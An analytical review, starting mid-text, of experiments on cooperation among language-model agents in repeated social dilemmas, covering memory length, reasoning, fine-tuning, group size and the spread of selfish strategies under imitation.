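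The 8-point drop in the partners' own cooperation is weak evidence that defection spread to them, because two separate sets of runs with three short-memory copies of GPT-OSS-20B differed by about 4 points (43.5 and 47.4 percent). With Llama-4-Scout, cooperation rose when one or two agents had long memories, so giving one agent a long memory does not reliably make the others cooperate less.

### Answering without written reasoning

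The agents in these experiments wrote out their reasoning before each move, and with a long record they could cite many past defections. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the main experiment but told the agents to output only their move. At length 80, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in four and the same in seven.

The largest difference was in the trust game, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100 percent of moves without written reasoning and 6.9 percent with it. Liu and colleagues single out the game with the largest gap for each model. In the other three games, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully at this memory length with or without written reasoning.

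About half of that gap was already present at length 2, so long memory doesn't explain that part. At that length, the model cooperated in 50.8 percent of moves with written reasoning and 100 percent without. When its copies answered directly, they never defected, so their record contained no defections to react to. Written reasoning seems to have produced the first defections, and we can't tell from this comparison how the model would have responded to defections when answering directly.

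Direct answering does not always help cooperation either. At length 80, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rose from 35.3 to 100 percent in the traveler's dilemma but fell from 53 percent to zero in the public goods game. It mostly repeated the same move, and an agent that does this is unaffected by its record, whether the move is good or bad for the group.

The GPT-OSS models cooperated less with longer memory under both instructions. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 96.8 percent at memory length 2 to 25.3 percent at length 80 in the prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 90.6 to 1.6 percent in the trust game. OpenAI trained both models to reason before answering, so the instruction not to reason may not have prevented hidden reasoning.

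The direct-answer results at length 3 look wrong. Several models behave much as they do with written reasoning, and very differently from how they behave with direct answers at lengths 2 and 5. Gemma-3-12B's contribution rate, for example, is zero at length 2, 79.2 percent at length 3 and zero again at length 5. The length 3 runs may have used the written-reasoning prompt by mistake. The comparisons at length 80 don't depend on them.

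### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues noticed that agents in the stable combinations wrote more about the future. To test whether such reasoning protects cooperation, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 written arguments that six models had produced in the public goods game. Another model graded candidate arguments on how much they looked ahead, how coherent they were and how specifically they used the record, and Liu and colleagues kept only those with high grades.

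| Mistral-7B at length 80 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

The improvement is large, but its cause is less certain. Liu and colleagues did not select the training examples by their final move, but 98 percent of the forward-looking arguments ended in cooperation, so Mistral-7B may simply have learned to cooperate. The results from other games don't clearly rule this out, because the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game label the cooperative move A0, as the training examples do.

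The traveler's dilemma is a better test, since its cooperative move is A3. The fine-tuned model did much better there too, although at some history lengths one or two of its eight runs still ended in a race to the lowest claim. Training a second copy on arguments about past rounds that still conclude in favor of cooperation would show whether the improvement depends on looking ahead.

The reported games are also all between copies of the fine-tuned model. An agent that cooperates with its own copies in every round might do the same with an exploiter. If it does, the training stopped cooperation from collapsing by removing retaliation, which made the model easy to exploit.

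### Grievance or lost expectations

Liu and colleagues' analysis of the agents' written arguments fits a decline in cooperative reasoning better than a rise in defensiveness, although they call the long-memory agents "grudge-holders". They counted cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual", and defensive words, such as "betray" and "risk", in the arguments of five models. Between memory lengths of 2 and 80, cooperative words became rarer in all five models, by 7 percent in Llama-4-Scout and 57 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. The frequency of defensive words changed little, from an 11 percent fall to a 7 percent rise.

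The counts and some of the printed arguments suggest lower expectations of cooperation more than growing resentment, which should have produced more talk of betrayal. For example, after many rounds of mutual defection in the trust game, a Gemma agent with 80 rounds in view notes that its partner "continues to consistently choose A1", the defecting move, and settles for 4 points a round without complaining about the partner.

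A GPT-OSS-20B agent that sees the past 20 rounds plans to contribute to the public good only after both other players contribute in the same round. Three agents with this rule never contribute again, even if none of them holds a grudge and each would join if the other two went first. The agents may be reading their record correctly, because defecting gives the highest payoff when a partner has defected 80 times and nothing will change its behaviour.

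Word counts are imprecise evidence, however. The sentence "Defection is optimal" counts as one defensive word and one cooperative word, because "optimal" is on the cooperative list. Agents that have stopped cooperating also have less cooperation to write about, so their use of fewer cooperative words may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Counting words just before the first defection in each run would help to separate cause from effect, although an agent's written argument may not reveal what determined its move.

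A similar problem affects the finding about forward-looking language. At length 80, forward-looking phrases made up 50 percent of the phrases counted in the stable combinations and 34 percent in the declining ones. But "maintain cooperation" counts as forward-looking and "consistently" as following history, so agents whose game is going well will tend to score higher on forward-looking language however they reason.

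An agent with a long memory of defections may defect because it holds a grievance or because it expects its partner to defect again. An experimenter could distinguish these motives by telling the agent that its partner will copy its last move from now on. Cooperation would then be the better strategy, so an agent that defected only because of low expectations should resume cooperating, while one that wanted to punish its partner should keep defecting.

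### What a clean record can't test

None of these games included an exploiter, so all the defections came from the models' own play, and some models hardly ever defected. In eight of the ten stable combinations, the cooperation rate at length 80 was 100.0 percent when rounded to one decimal place, so the agents saw almost no defections. These runs can't show how a model would respond to a long record of defections.

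Only two stable combinations of model and game provide even a mild test, both with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. At its cooperation rates, an 80-round record would contain about five defections on average in the public goods game and three in the trust game. Llama-3.3-70B's results are a reason not to read too much into the other stable combinations. It kept a clean record in three games, but its cooperation collapsed in the trust game, the only one in which its copies defected regularly.

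Liu and colleagues argue that stronger models notice defections and overcome their influence, since some mention defection in up to about 90 percent of their arguments and still cooperate. But an agent can also mention defection as an option it has rejected. In one printed example, Llama-4-Scout considers undercutting a partner that has been claiming 5, but decides against it because the partner might retaliate.

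A long record might be useful when the group contains an exploiter. A partner that defects every third round shows at most one defection in a two-round record, the same as a reliable partner that has just made a mistake. In an 80-round record, it shows 26 or 27. The reputation systems discussed later depend on this kind of evidence. An agent can also be unforgiving without a long record. GPT-4 responded to a single defection by defecting for the rest of a ten-round game.

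### People with short records

Liu and colleagues compare their results to an experiment with people, *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In that experiment, 368 students played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs divided by 100. They played in groups of eight, were anonymously re-paired every round, and saw their last 0 to 4 encounters with their current partner. Because partners were anonymous, students could not use anything else they remembered about them.

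Cooperation in the second half of the game peaked at about 60 percent when students saw two encounters. It was significantly lower with none or with four. Most students were conditional cooperators, and Ma and colleagues model the chance that one of them cooperates with another as

(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L),

where L is the number of encounters shown and n the number in which the partner cooperated. The first factor lowers cooperation after defections, and does so more strongly when L is larger. The second reflects the temptation to defect even against a reliable partner, which weakens as the clean record grows. Ma and colleagues estimate α at about 0.097 and σ at about 0.30.

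With these values, the chance of cooperating after a clean record rises from 70 percent at L = 1 to 91 percent at L = 2 and 99 percent at L = 4. If the partner defected in half of the encounters, the chance falls from 80 percent at L = 2 to 76 percent at L = 4. Longer memory thus stabilizes good relationships and makes bad ones harder to repair, much as it seems to in the models.

The resemblance is limited. The students saw at most four encounters, so their results can't be extended to 80. In the same game, five of the seven language models cooperated almost always at every memory length from 1 to 80, while GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell much further than the students' did.

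Results on memory from evolutionary theory are also mixed. In the model of *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, perfect memory leads to more cooperation, but "memory" there refers to the payoffs players remember when they compare strategies, not how much of a partner's conduct they recall when they choose a move.

### Agents that can walk away

In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model. It is a closed commercial model, a type Liu and colleagues did not test, and cooperation declined even more steeply with it. The 100 agents move around a plane and play a prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby. Each remembers its last 0 to 3 encounters with every neighbour. In one version, the agents also have random personalities, given as scores for traits such as agreeableness.

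| Encounters remembered | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

Cooperation was highest with no memory. This need not contradict the results at length 0 above, because agents in this experiment always see what their neighbours are currently doing and can respond to the latest move even without memory. In both experiments, cooperation was high when agents had a little information about others and often lower when they had more.

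Cooperation declined much more steeply when agents had personalities. Less agreeable agents cooperated less, so some of the defections that others remembered came from agents inclined to defect anyway.

The simulation also flips each agent's chosen move with a probability of 3 percent. Agents without memory had 17.6 neighbours on average, so at least one neighbour's move was flipped in about 42 percent of steps. An agent that remembers these accidental moves regularly has reason to defect or leave. When agents remembered three encounters, the average number of neighbours fell to 2.5.

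Hishiki and colleagues also used a program to rate the tone of sentences about the past in the agents' written reasons, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average fell from +0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with a memory of three encounters. A similar drop appeared within the first 30 steps, which they take as a sign that the model itself interprets memories negatively. But half of the agents started as defectors, so there were many defections to report from the first step, and the negative tone may simply describe them accurately.

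### The form of the record

More history can also increase cooperation. Llama 2 drifted back to cooperating with a constant defector when Fontana and colleagues showed it the full history, and it cooperated fully after round 50. This looks more like a failure to use the record than like forgiveness. The length of the record made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

Deployed agents may work from summaries of past events instead of full transcripts, as the agents in Chen and colleagues' network partly did. Liu and colleagues suggested selective forgetting and summaries as possible remedies but did not test them.

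In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied the form of the record in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between copies of newer models, presenting the same history as a table or as prose, with or without statistics such as each player's cooperation rate. The largest difference between any two versions was 6.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Only the difference for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant. They did not vary the number of rounds shown.

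The layout of another part of the prompt had a much larger effect. Ye and colleagues' prompt briefly described each agent as a strategic player who looks for patterns to exploit. When they changed this description from plain sentences to a list with nearly the same content, GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2 to 23.0 percent. Liu and colleagues used one basic prompt for all their models, so different wording could considerably change their cooperation rates, and perhaps the memory lengths at which cooperation collapses.

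## Are larger groups more prone to collapse?

Most of the games described so far had between two and six players, but an online service that AI assistants share could have hundreds of users. Larger groups of language-model agents have done worse in several experiments, though the incentives usually changed with group size. In theory, one exploiter does less damage in a larger group, but mistakes become more frequent and it becomes harder to retaliate against only the agents that defected.

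The table covers the four group sizes that Willis and colleagues use. The first column of results is for their resource game, and the last two are for their public goods game. The figures for mistakes are based on the assumption that each player errs in 1 percent of rounds.

| Players | Next round's stock after one player defects | First mistake, on average | Share of retaliation that hits the exploiter | Private cost of contributing 1 unit |
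|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | round 25 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 97% | round 7 | 7% | 0.88 |
| 64 | 99% | round 2 | 1.6% | 0.97 |
| 256 | 99.8% | round 1 | 0.4% | 0.99 |

### One exploiter among many

In the resource game, a restrained player takes half of an equal share of the stock and a defector takes the whole share. If a fraction d of the players defects when the stock is full, (1 − d)/2 of it remains after the harvest. A remainder S then grows by 2S(1 − S), which here equals (1 − d²)/2, so the next round starts with

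(1 − d)/2 + (1 − d²)/2 = 1 − d/2 − d²/2.

If one of four players defects, d is 1/4 and the formula gives 84 percent, as in the earlier example. If one of 64 defects, the stock falls only to 99 percent. If nobody reacts, it eventually levels off at 98 percent, compared with 44 percent in the small group.

A larger group is safer only if it still contains just one exploiter. If a quarter of the players defect, the damage is the same at any group size. The stock can survive indefinitely as long as fewer than a third of the players defect, which allows one defector among four or 21 among 64.

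The rules also have to limit how much one player can take. GovSim has no such limit, so a single fisher can ask for the whole lake no matter how many others fish there.

In the public goods game, one free rider reduces every other player's payoff by 0.5 units a round in a group of four, but by only 0.03 in a group of 64, where the others hardly notice the loss. The free rider also gains more from defecting in the larger group, 0.97 units instead of 0.5.

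### More players, more mistakes

If n players each err independently in 1 percent of rounds, the chance of at least one error in a round is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. On average, the first error then comes after about 50 rounds with two players, 20 with five and two with 64. If everybody plays grim trigger, that first error ends cooperation.

Forgiving one defection per round helps a small group much more than a large one. Two or more players err in the same round about once every 1,700 rounds in a group of four, but about once every seven rounds in a group of 64.

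The result reverses if players tolerate a share of defectors instead of a fixed number. Suppose each player cooperates as long as at least half the group did in the previous round. More than 30 of 64 players would then have to err in the same round to end cooperation, which will practically never happen. Larger groups are therefore more vulnerable to mistakes only if the players' tolerance doesn't grow with the group.

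An unusually uncooperative member has much the same effect as a mistake. If 5 percent of agents defect on their first move, 81 percent of randomly drawn groups of four contain no such agent, compared with only 4 percent of groups of 64.

### Retaliation without a target

A player who withholds a contribution in protest reduces every other player's payoff by the same amount. The exploiter bears a third of the total loss in a group of four, but only 1/63 of it in a group of 64. In the larger group the exploiter loses just 0.03 units, so a single retaliator can't deter it.

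A whole group can still deter a defector. If all the others play grim trigger, a defector gets 3 − 2/n units once and 1 unit in each later round, compared with 2 units a round for cooperating. By the formula given earlier, the threat is sufficient when the chance of another round is at least (n − 2)/(2n − 2). That is 0.33 with four players and 0.49 with 64, so a selfish player who expects a long game would cooperate in either group. But in the larger group, a mistake ends cooperation under grim trigger after about two rounds. A more tolerant rule survives mistakes but also lets a lone exploiter go unpunished.

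Players could avoid this trade-off if they knew who had defected, but in the games of Willis and colleagues they see only how many did. In a group of 64 players with a 1 percent error rate, players make 0.64 mistakes per round on average. A player who sees about one defection in every round can't tell whether one agent is exploiting the group or different agents are making mistakes. If players could see who defected, a few rounds would usually be enough to tell.

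### Groups of up to 256 programs

Willis and colleagues tested group size with the strategy programs described earlier. For each model and game, they formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with every possible mix of cooperatively and selfishly prompted programs. They drew 200 random groups for each mix and let each group play 20 rounds. They scored each group's total payoff as "welfare efficiency", which runs from 0 percent for the worst possible total to 100 percent for the best. In the public goods game, welfare efficiency equals the percentage of moves that are contributions, because each contribution adds one unit to the group's total at every group size.

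In that game, efficiency collapsed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini when the share of cooperatively prompted programs was around 40 percent. GPT groups with a selfish majority did nearly as badly as possible. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite maintained good efficiency even when every program had a selfish prompt. Willis and colleagues mention an effect of group size only for their other two games.

For each model and attitude, they print the program closest to the average fingerprint. Group size may matter little here because GPT's cooperative and selfish programs both respond to the share of players who contribute. The cooperative program contributes as long as at least half of all players, including itself, contributed in the previous round. The selfish one defects at first, contributes from round three if at least half of its opponents have been contributing, and defects again in the last round.

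In a group of 64 with 32 copies of the cooperative program and 32 of the selfish one, 92.5 percent of moves are contributions. Replacing one cooperative copy with a selfish one lowers this to 2.4 percent, because 31 contributors are one too few to sustain cooperation. In a group of four, the figure is 92.5 percent with two copies of each program and 1.3 percent with one cooperative copy and three selfish ones. The tipping point depends on the share of cooperative programs, not on the size of the group. The real sets are more varied than this pair, and their collapse near a 40 percent cooperative share suggests that they are also slightly more lenient.

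The printed cooperative programs from Claude and Gemini also use a threshold of about half the group. Among 64 copies of any one of the three programs, a single exploiter would not start a cascade.

In the collective-risk game, where half the group must contribute, efficiency fell faster in larger groups when most programs were selfish. Chance alone could produce this. If each player contributes 40 percent of the time, a group of four reaches the target of two contributors in 52 percent of rounds, but a group of 64 reaches its target in only about 7 percent. If each player contributes 60 percent of the time, the group of four succeeds in 82 percent of rounds and the group of 64 in 96 percent. The share of players who contribute stays closer to its average in a larger group, which hurts the group only if that average is too low.

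All these comparisons keep the share of selfish programs the same across group sizes, for example one among four and 16 among 64. They therefore don't show whether a single exploiter does less harm in a larger group. The sweeps include groups with exactly one selfish program, so a simple next step would be to compare those across sizes.

### Why Gemini was robust in one game and not in another

Gemini did best in the public goods game even though its cooperative programs are stricter than Claude's or GPT's. The sweeps also include selfish programs, and Gemini's are the least selfish. They contribute in the first round far more often than the other models' selfish programs do, and they contribute more in every round except the last. A strict rule does no harm as long as everybody contributes, so a group that starts out contributing can keep cooperating even if its members would not tolerate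 much defection.

This difference is hard to see in the fingerprints. Averaged over all histories, Gemini's selfish programs cooperate 14 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for Claude's and 9 percent for GPT's. But these averages mostly reflect the last round, when nearly all selfish programs defect. The program that Willis and colleagues print as typical of Gemini's selfish set defects in the first round, so it doesn't show the early cooperation that seems to matter most.

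Gemini's cooperative and selfish programs are also more alike. The distance between the centres of the two sets is 0.9 times the typical spread within a set, compared with 2.0 for Claude and 1.8 for GPT. Replacing a cooperative program with a selfish one therefore makes less difference. This is good for the group, but it may also mean that users who asked for a selfish assistant didn't get one.

In the resource game, the ranking was reversed. Gemini's groups of four did well with every mix of cooperative and selfish programs, but its groups of 64 were only 50 percent efficient even when all their programs had cooperative prompts. Efficiency is measured between the worst possible total over 20 rounds, one full stock, and the best, 10.5 full stocks, so 50 percent corresponds to 5.75 full stocks. Claude and GPT were highly efficient at all group sizes when every program had a cooperative prompt,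 but did worse in larger groups when most programs were selfish.

Willis and colleagues don't explain Gemini's failure. If many of its programs show restraint only when nearly all others do, a large group will almost always contain a member whose behavior makes them stop. Such members may have come from the wording of the prompts. A quarter of the cooperative programs came from prompts that used the word "collective", and in the resource game these programs resembled the selfish sets more than the other cooperative programs. A group of 64 contains 16 of them on average, while about a third of groups of four contain none. But the same was true of Claude and GPT, whose large groups did well, so the word can't fully explain Gemini's failure.

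### Size and incentive change together

The public goods game doubles contributions at every group size. A player who contributes 1 unit in a group of n gets back 2/n, which is 0.5 with four players and 0.03 with 64. The player's net loss therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.97, which alone might lead players to contribute less in larger groups. Group size also changes the incentive in the resource game. Defecting doubles a player's harvest at any size, but it lowers the next round's stock by 16 percent with four players and by less than 1 percent with 64.

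Private returns do affect some language models. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open models at successive stages of training, with copies of each model playing one another for 200 rounds. When the return on each contributed unit fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and agents could see 40 rounds, the contribution rate dropped from 42.2 to 31.4 percent in the most fully trained versions, but only from 59.8 to 57.2 percent in versions that had only been pretrained.

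The incentive's role in the sweeps is less clear. A finished program can respond to the private return only if its code takes that return into account. Of the six printed programs for the public goods game, only Gemini's two do so directly. They set their thresholds by dividing the number of players by the multiplier, so they require more contributors when the return is lower. In the sweeps, however, this quotient is always half the group, so a larger group doesn't have to contribute at a higher rate to satisfy them. Claude's selfish program is actually more likely to contribute in a larger group when all its opponents contribute. Except in the first two rounds and the last, it then contributes with a probability of 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. The programs that Willis and colleagues don't print may respond differently. The change in incentives also affects what each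 strategy earns, and so which strategies other users copy, as the next section discusses.

A fairer test would hold the private return at 0.5, which requires a multiplier of 32 for 64 players. Gemini's printed cooperative program would then need only two cooperating opponents out of 63, instead of 32. Large groups might prove extremely robust in such a test, but each contribution would also be worth 32 units to the group instead of 2. No experiment can hold both the private return and the benefit to the group constant as group size changes, so it would be best to run one version with each held constant.

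In research on people, the effect of group size on cooperation depends on how the payoffs are set. *Translucent Players* (2014) cites several studies in which contributions to a public good rise with both the number of players and the private return. A model in *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) also predicts that contributions rise with group size if the private return stays constant. But it predicts that cooperation falls as the group grows in a many-player prisoner's dilemma with a fixed cost and benefit.

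### Groups of live models

The largest decline with group size among agents that a model controls throughout the game comes from GovSim. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran it with 5 to 100 agents, which all used the same Qwen model and could not communicate. They compared six existing prompting methods with a new one, in which each agent works out a division of labour from the situation and its own label. With five agents, runs lasted an average of 16 to 59 percent of the twelve months under the existing methods, and 85 percent under the new one. All six existing methods did worse as agents were added, and had almost completely failed by 50 agents. The new method kept survival steady up to 20 agents in the fishery and the pasture.

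The resource stayed at 100 units as the group grew, so the amount each agent could sustainably take fell from 10 units to half a unit. Agents must harvest whole units, so in a group of 100, even a modest-looking request for one unit is twice an agent's share. To keep the harvest sustainable, half the agents would have to take nothing while the rest took one unit each.

Some agents also overharvested in the first month, before they had seen anyone else's harvest and could retaliate. In the pasture with 100 agents, more than a fifth of the agents under four of the existing methods asked for at least half the pool, and two such requests are enough to empty it. Under two of these methods, the agents calculated how much a single harvester could take but failed to divide it by the size of the group. Under the other two, they expected the others to overharvest and tried to harvest before them. Because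 GovSim does not limit individual harvests, each additional agent is another chance for such an error.

Yuan and colleagues also found that copies of a model can make the same mistake together. In longer runs, agents using their method usually harvested the sustainable half of the pool, until one month they divided the whole pool among themselves. The calculation above assumed that players err independently. If they err together, a large group may not make mistakes more often than a small one, but a tolerant rule offers no protection when nearly everyone defects at once.

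In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), Muralidharan, Kwak and An avoided one of these problems by holding the private return at 0.4. They tested whether small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models contribute more in public goods games when they must state, after each round, what others typically give and what they ought to give. The benefit of asking did not differ significantly between groups of three, four and six. In groups of eight, it was 0.62 units smaller than in comparable groups of four, on a scale from 0 to 10.

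That is weak evidence that a measure which supports cooperation works less well in larger groups, because the overall test for a difference between groups of four and eight was not significant (p = 0.085). Muralidharan and colleagues report how the benefit of asking changed with group size, but not whether larger groups contributed more or less overall. The multiplier in their games also had to double, from 1.6 in groups of four to 3.2 in groups of eight.

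Live agents may also have trouble reading a large group. A program can count 31 cooperators among 63 opponents exactly, but a model reading a long list may not notice which side is ahead. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) discusses an experiment by De Marzo, Castellano and García in which models saw their peers' opinions and tended to adopt the majority's. Llama-3-70B agents could reach consensus only in groups of up to about 50. More capable models showed no such limit in groups of up to about 1,000, the largest tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the limit to agents becoming worse at detecting a weak majority as the list grows.

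Nobody gains by defecting in that task, so it doesn't directly test exploitation. But a conditional cooperator needs the same ability. If it can't tell whether slightly more or slightly less than half the group cooperated, it can't apply its threshold precisely, and the sharp tipping point of the programs may become a gradual decline.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also found that group size affected outcomes in a coordination game, but the effect did not steadily rise or fall with size, and it varied between models. Above a critical size, outcomes became predictable from the agents' average behaviour. This fits the calculation for the collective-risk game, in which a larger group amplifies whatever tendency its members already have.

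## Can exploiters take over a population when successful agents are copied?

The comparisons of group size held the mix of agents fixed. In practice, strategies that earn more can become more common, because users may switch to an assistant that served someone else better and developers may keep the versions that score highest. Exploiters benefit from this whenever the agents around them keep cooperating. Retaliation usually keeps exploiters from taking over in simulations of two-player games, but in simulations of large anonymous groups, selfish agents have taken over and cooperation has collapsed.

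### The copying rule

Willis and colleagues and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* use the same rule for payoff-biased imitation. An agent compares its payoff with that of another agent, picked at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × payoff gap)),

where the payoff gap is the other agent's payoff minus its own and β sets the strength of selection. If both earned the same, the chance of copying is 50 percent. It rises towards 100 percent as the other agent's lead grows and falls towards zero as the other agent drops behind.

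Both studies set β to 1, but selection is much stronger in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* because the two measure payoffs on different scales. Willis and colleagues rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible gap is 1 and the chance of copying always lies between 27 and 73 percent. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* uses the units of its game, in which each player starts with 40, and a lead of 2 units makes copying 88 percent likely.

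A strategy reaches fixation when every agent in the population uses it. Copying then changes nothing, and only a mutation (a random change of strategy) can introduce a different strategy. A new strategy can reach fixation by luck alone. If all strategies earned the same payoff, one that started with a single agent in a population of N would reach fixation with probability 1/N, or about 8 percent in a population of 12. Selection favours a new strategy if its probability of fixation is higher than 1/N.

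### An exploiter's score over ten rounds

Suppose each pair of agents in a population plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows what the row strategy earns from one partner.

| | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

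A lone exploiter among unconditional cooperators earns 50 from each partner, while the cooperators earn 30 from each other. Its strategy takes over, as in the one-round case described earlier, even though everyone then earns less.

Tit-for-tat players keep the same exploiter out. The threshold of one seventeenth given earlier follows from the table, because tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection when its share x of the population satisfies

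30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x), or x > 1/17.

In a match of m rounds, the threshold is 1/(2m − 3), which is one third for three rounds and about 0.5% for 100 rounds. Longer matches therefore make it easier for retaliators to keep exploiters out and displace them.

Retaliation can therefore contribute to a defection cascade within a game and still protect the population. It reduces what an exploiter earns, so fewer agents copy the exploiter, even if it is a script that no threat can deter.

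Unconditional cooperators weaken this protection. While no exploiter is present, they earn as much as tit-for-tat players, so selection doesn't keep them rare. If they make up a share a of a population that otherwise plays tit-for-tat, a new exploiter earns 50a + 14(1 − a) per partner. This exceeds the 30 that the existing agents earn from each other once a is above four ninths, or about 44 percent. The exploiters then multiply and replace the unconditional cooperators. Once those are gone, tit-for-tat can recover only if it still makes up more than one seventeenth of the population.

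Neuroscience News' *AI Personalities Evolve in Game Theory Experiment* reports a similar result from an older simulation of evolving AI agents. Suzuki, one of the researchers, said that other agents replaced "excessively cooperative groups".

### Written strategies in pairs

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) had language models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and simulated how these spread through a population. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models, in a different study from the one on Chinese models described earlier. In both studies, the agents are programs that a model wrote in advance, so no model makes decisions during play.

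For each model and style of prompt, Zúñiga Bolívar collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, each a program. A population has 12 agents. Each agent has one of these three attitudes and draws a program with that attitude for each match of 1,000 rounds. The simulation is a Moran process. In each step, one agent reproduces, with a chance that grows with its payoff, and its copy replaces another agent. This continues until all agents have the same attitude, which is called fixation. The table shows the percentage of 500 runs in which the aggressive attitude reached fixation, for some of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10 percent chance of being flipped.

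| Aggressive takeovers | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | 4 of 12, with noise | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct prompt | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised strategies | 23 | 29 | 59 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, game disguised as a story | 24 | 40 | 65 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, direct prompt | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| Expected without selection | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

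Without noise, aggressive strategies took over less often than expected by chance in all 12 combinations, even when they started with eight of the 12 agents. With equal starting numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the 12 combinations, and neutral strategies in the other two.

This is because cooperative programs scored about as well as aggressive ones when the two met, and much better with each other than aggressive ones did with each other. Among Claude's directly prompted strategies, a cooperative and an aggressive program each earned about 1.89 points a round when paired, while two cooperative programs earned 2.98 each and two aggressive ones 1.00 each. In a group of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, an aggressive agent averages 1.32 points a round and a cooperative one 2.19.

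Noise, which disrupts cooperation between retaliating programs, raised the number of aggressive takeovers in all 12 combinations that began with equal numbers. When aggressive agents also had an initial majority, they won in 52 to 77 percent of runs. In most combinations this was still no more than the 67 percent expected by chance. (Zúñiga Bolívar's text counts two combinations above that level, but his table shows three.)

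Aggressive strategies can take over a population without cooperation collapsing. When Claude criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones won far more often, but two of them then earned 2.43 points a round from each other instead of 1.00. A population of these strategies, though labelled aggressive, would earn only about a fifth less than it would under full cooperation. We can't tell much about welfare from which type of strategy wins unless we also know how the winners treat each other.

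In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) also studied model-written programs, but theirs could read the opponent's code. Kimi-K2, an open model, wrote programs with one of three goals: to maximize its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to use deception where that helped. The programs played ten matches of ten rounds each, and between matches the model could inspect the opponent's code and rewrite its own.

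Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into a table and calculated from it how the three types would spread in an infinitely large population. If type i makes up a share x_i, the share changes at the rate

x_i × (payoff of type i − average payoff in the population).

Under this equation, known as replicator dynamics, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population are both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. The starting mix therefore determines which type takes over, much as it does when tit-for-tat competes with constant defection.

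In a second game, two players move around a grid and collect coins. When one takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The plain payoff maximizers took over from every starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that retaliation is easy to program in the prisoner's dilemma, where tit-for-tat takes a few lines, but much harder on a grid. If so, how well a population resists exploiters depends partly on whether its members can work out how to retaliate.

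### Groups of four and of 64

In the later study by Willis and colleagues, the strategy programs described earlier compete in groups. Each population has 512 simulated users, and each user has an assistant that uses one of the three models and a cooperative or selfish prompt. In every generation, each user's program plays four games in random groups. Each user then compares results with one other user and may copy that user's model and prompt type. The model and prompt type also each have a 0.25 percent chance of mutating.

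Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. The table shows the average percentage of users with each combination over the last 100 generations.

| | Public goods, groups of 4 | Collective risk, 4 | Shared resource, 4 | Public goods, groups of 64 | Collective risk, 64 | Shared resource, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, cooperative | 13 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
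| Claude, selfish | 24 | 31 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Gemini, cooperative | 17 | 4 | 43 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini, selfish | 27 | 13 | 41 | 16 | 6 | 14 |
| GPT, cooperative | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT, selfish | 9 | 38 | 2 | 65 | 80 | 29 |
| All cooperative prompts | 40 | 18 | 56 | 11 | 9 | 19 |
| Welfare efficiency | 65 | 57 | 91 | 4 | 23 | 15 |

In groups of 64, selfish prompts dominate all three games and welfare is poor. Efficiency in the public goods game is 4 percent, which means that programs contribute in only 4 percent of their moves. The 23 percent efficiency in the collective-risk game is also poor, because a group of 64 would score 24 percent if nobody ever contributed. Such a group scores above zero because the worst possible result is to fall one contributor short and waste everyone else's contributions.

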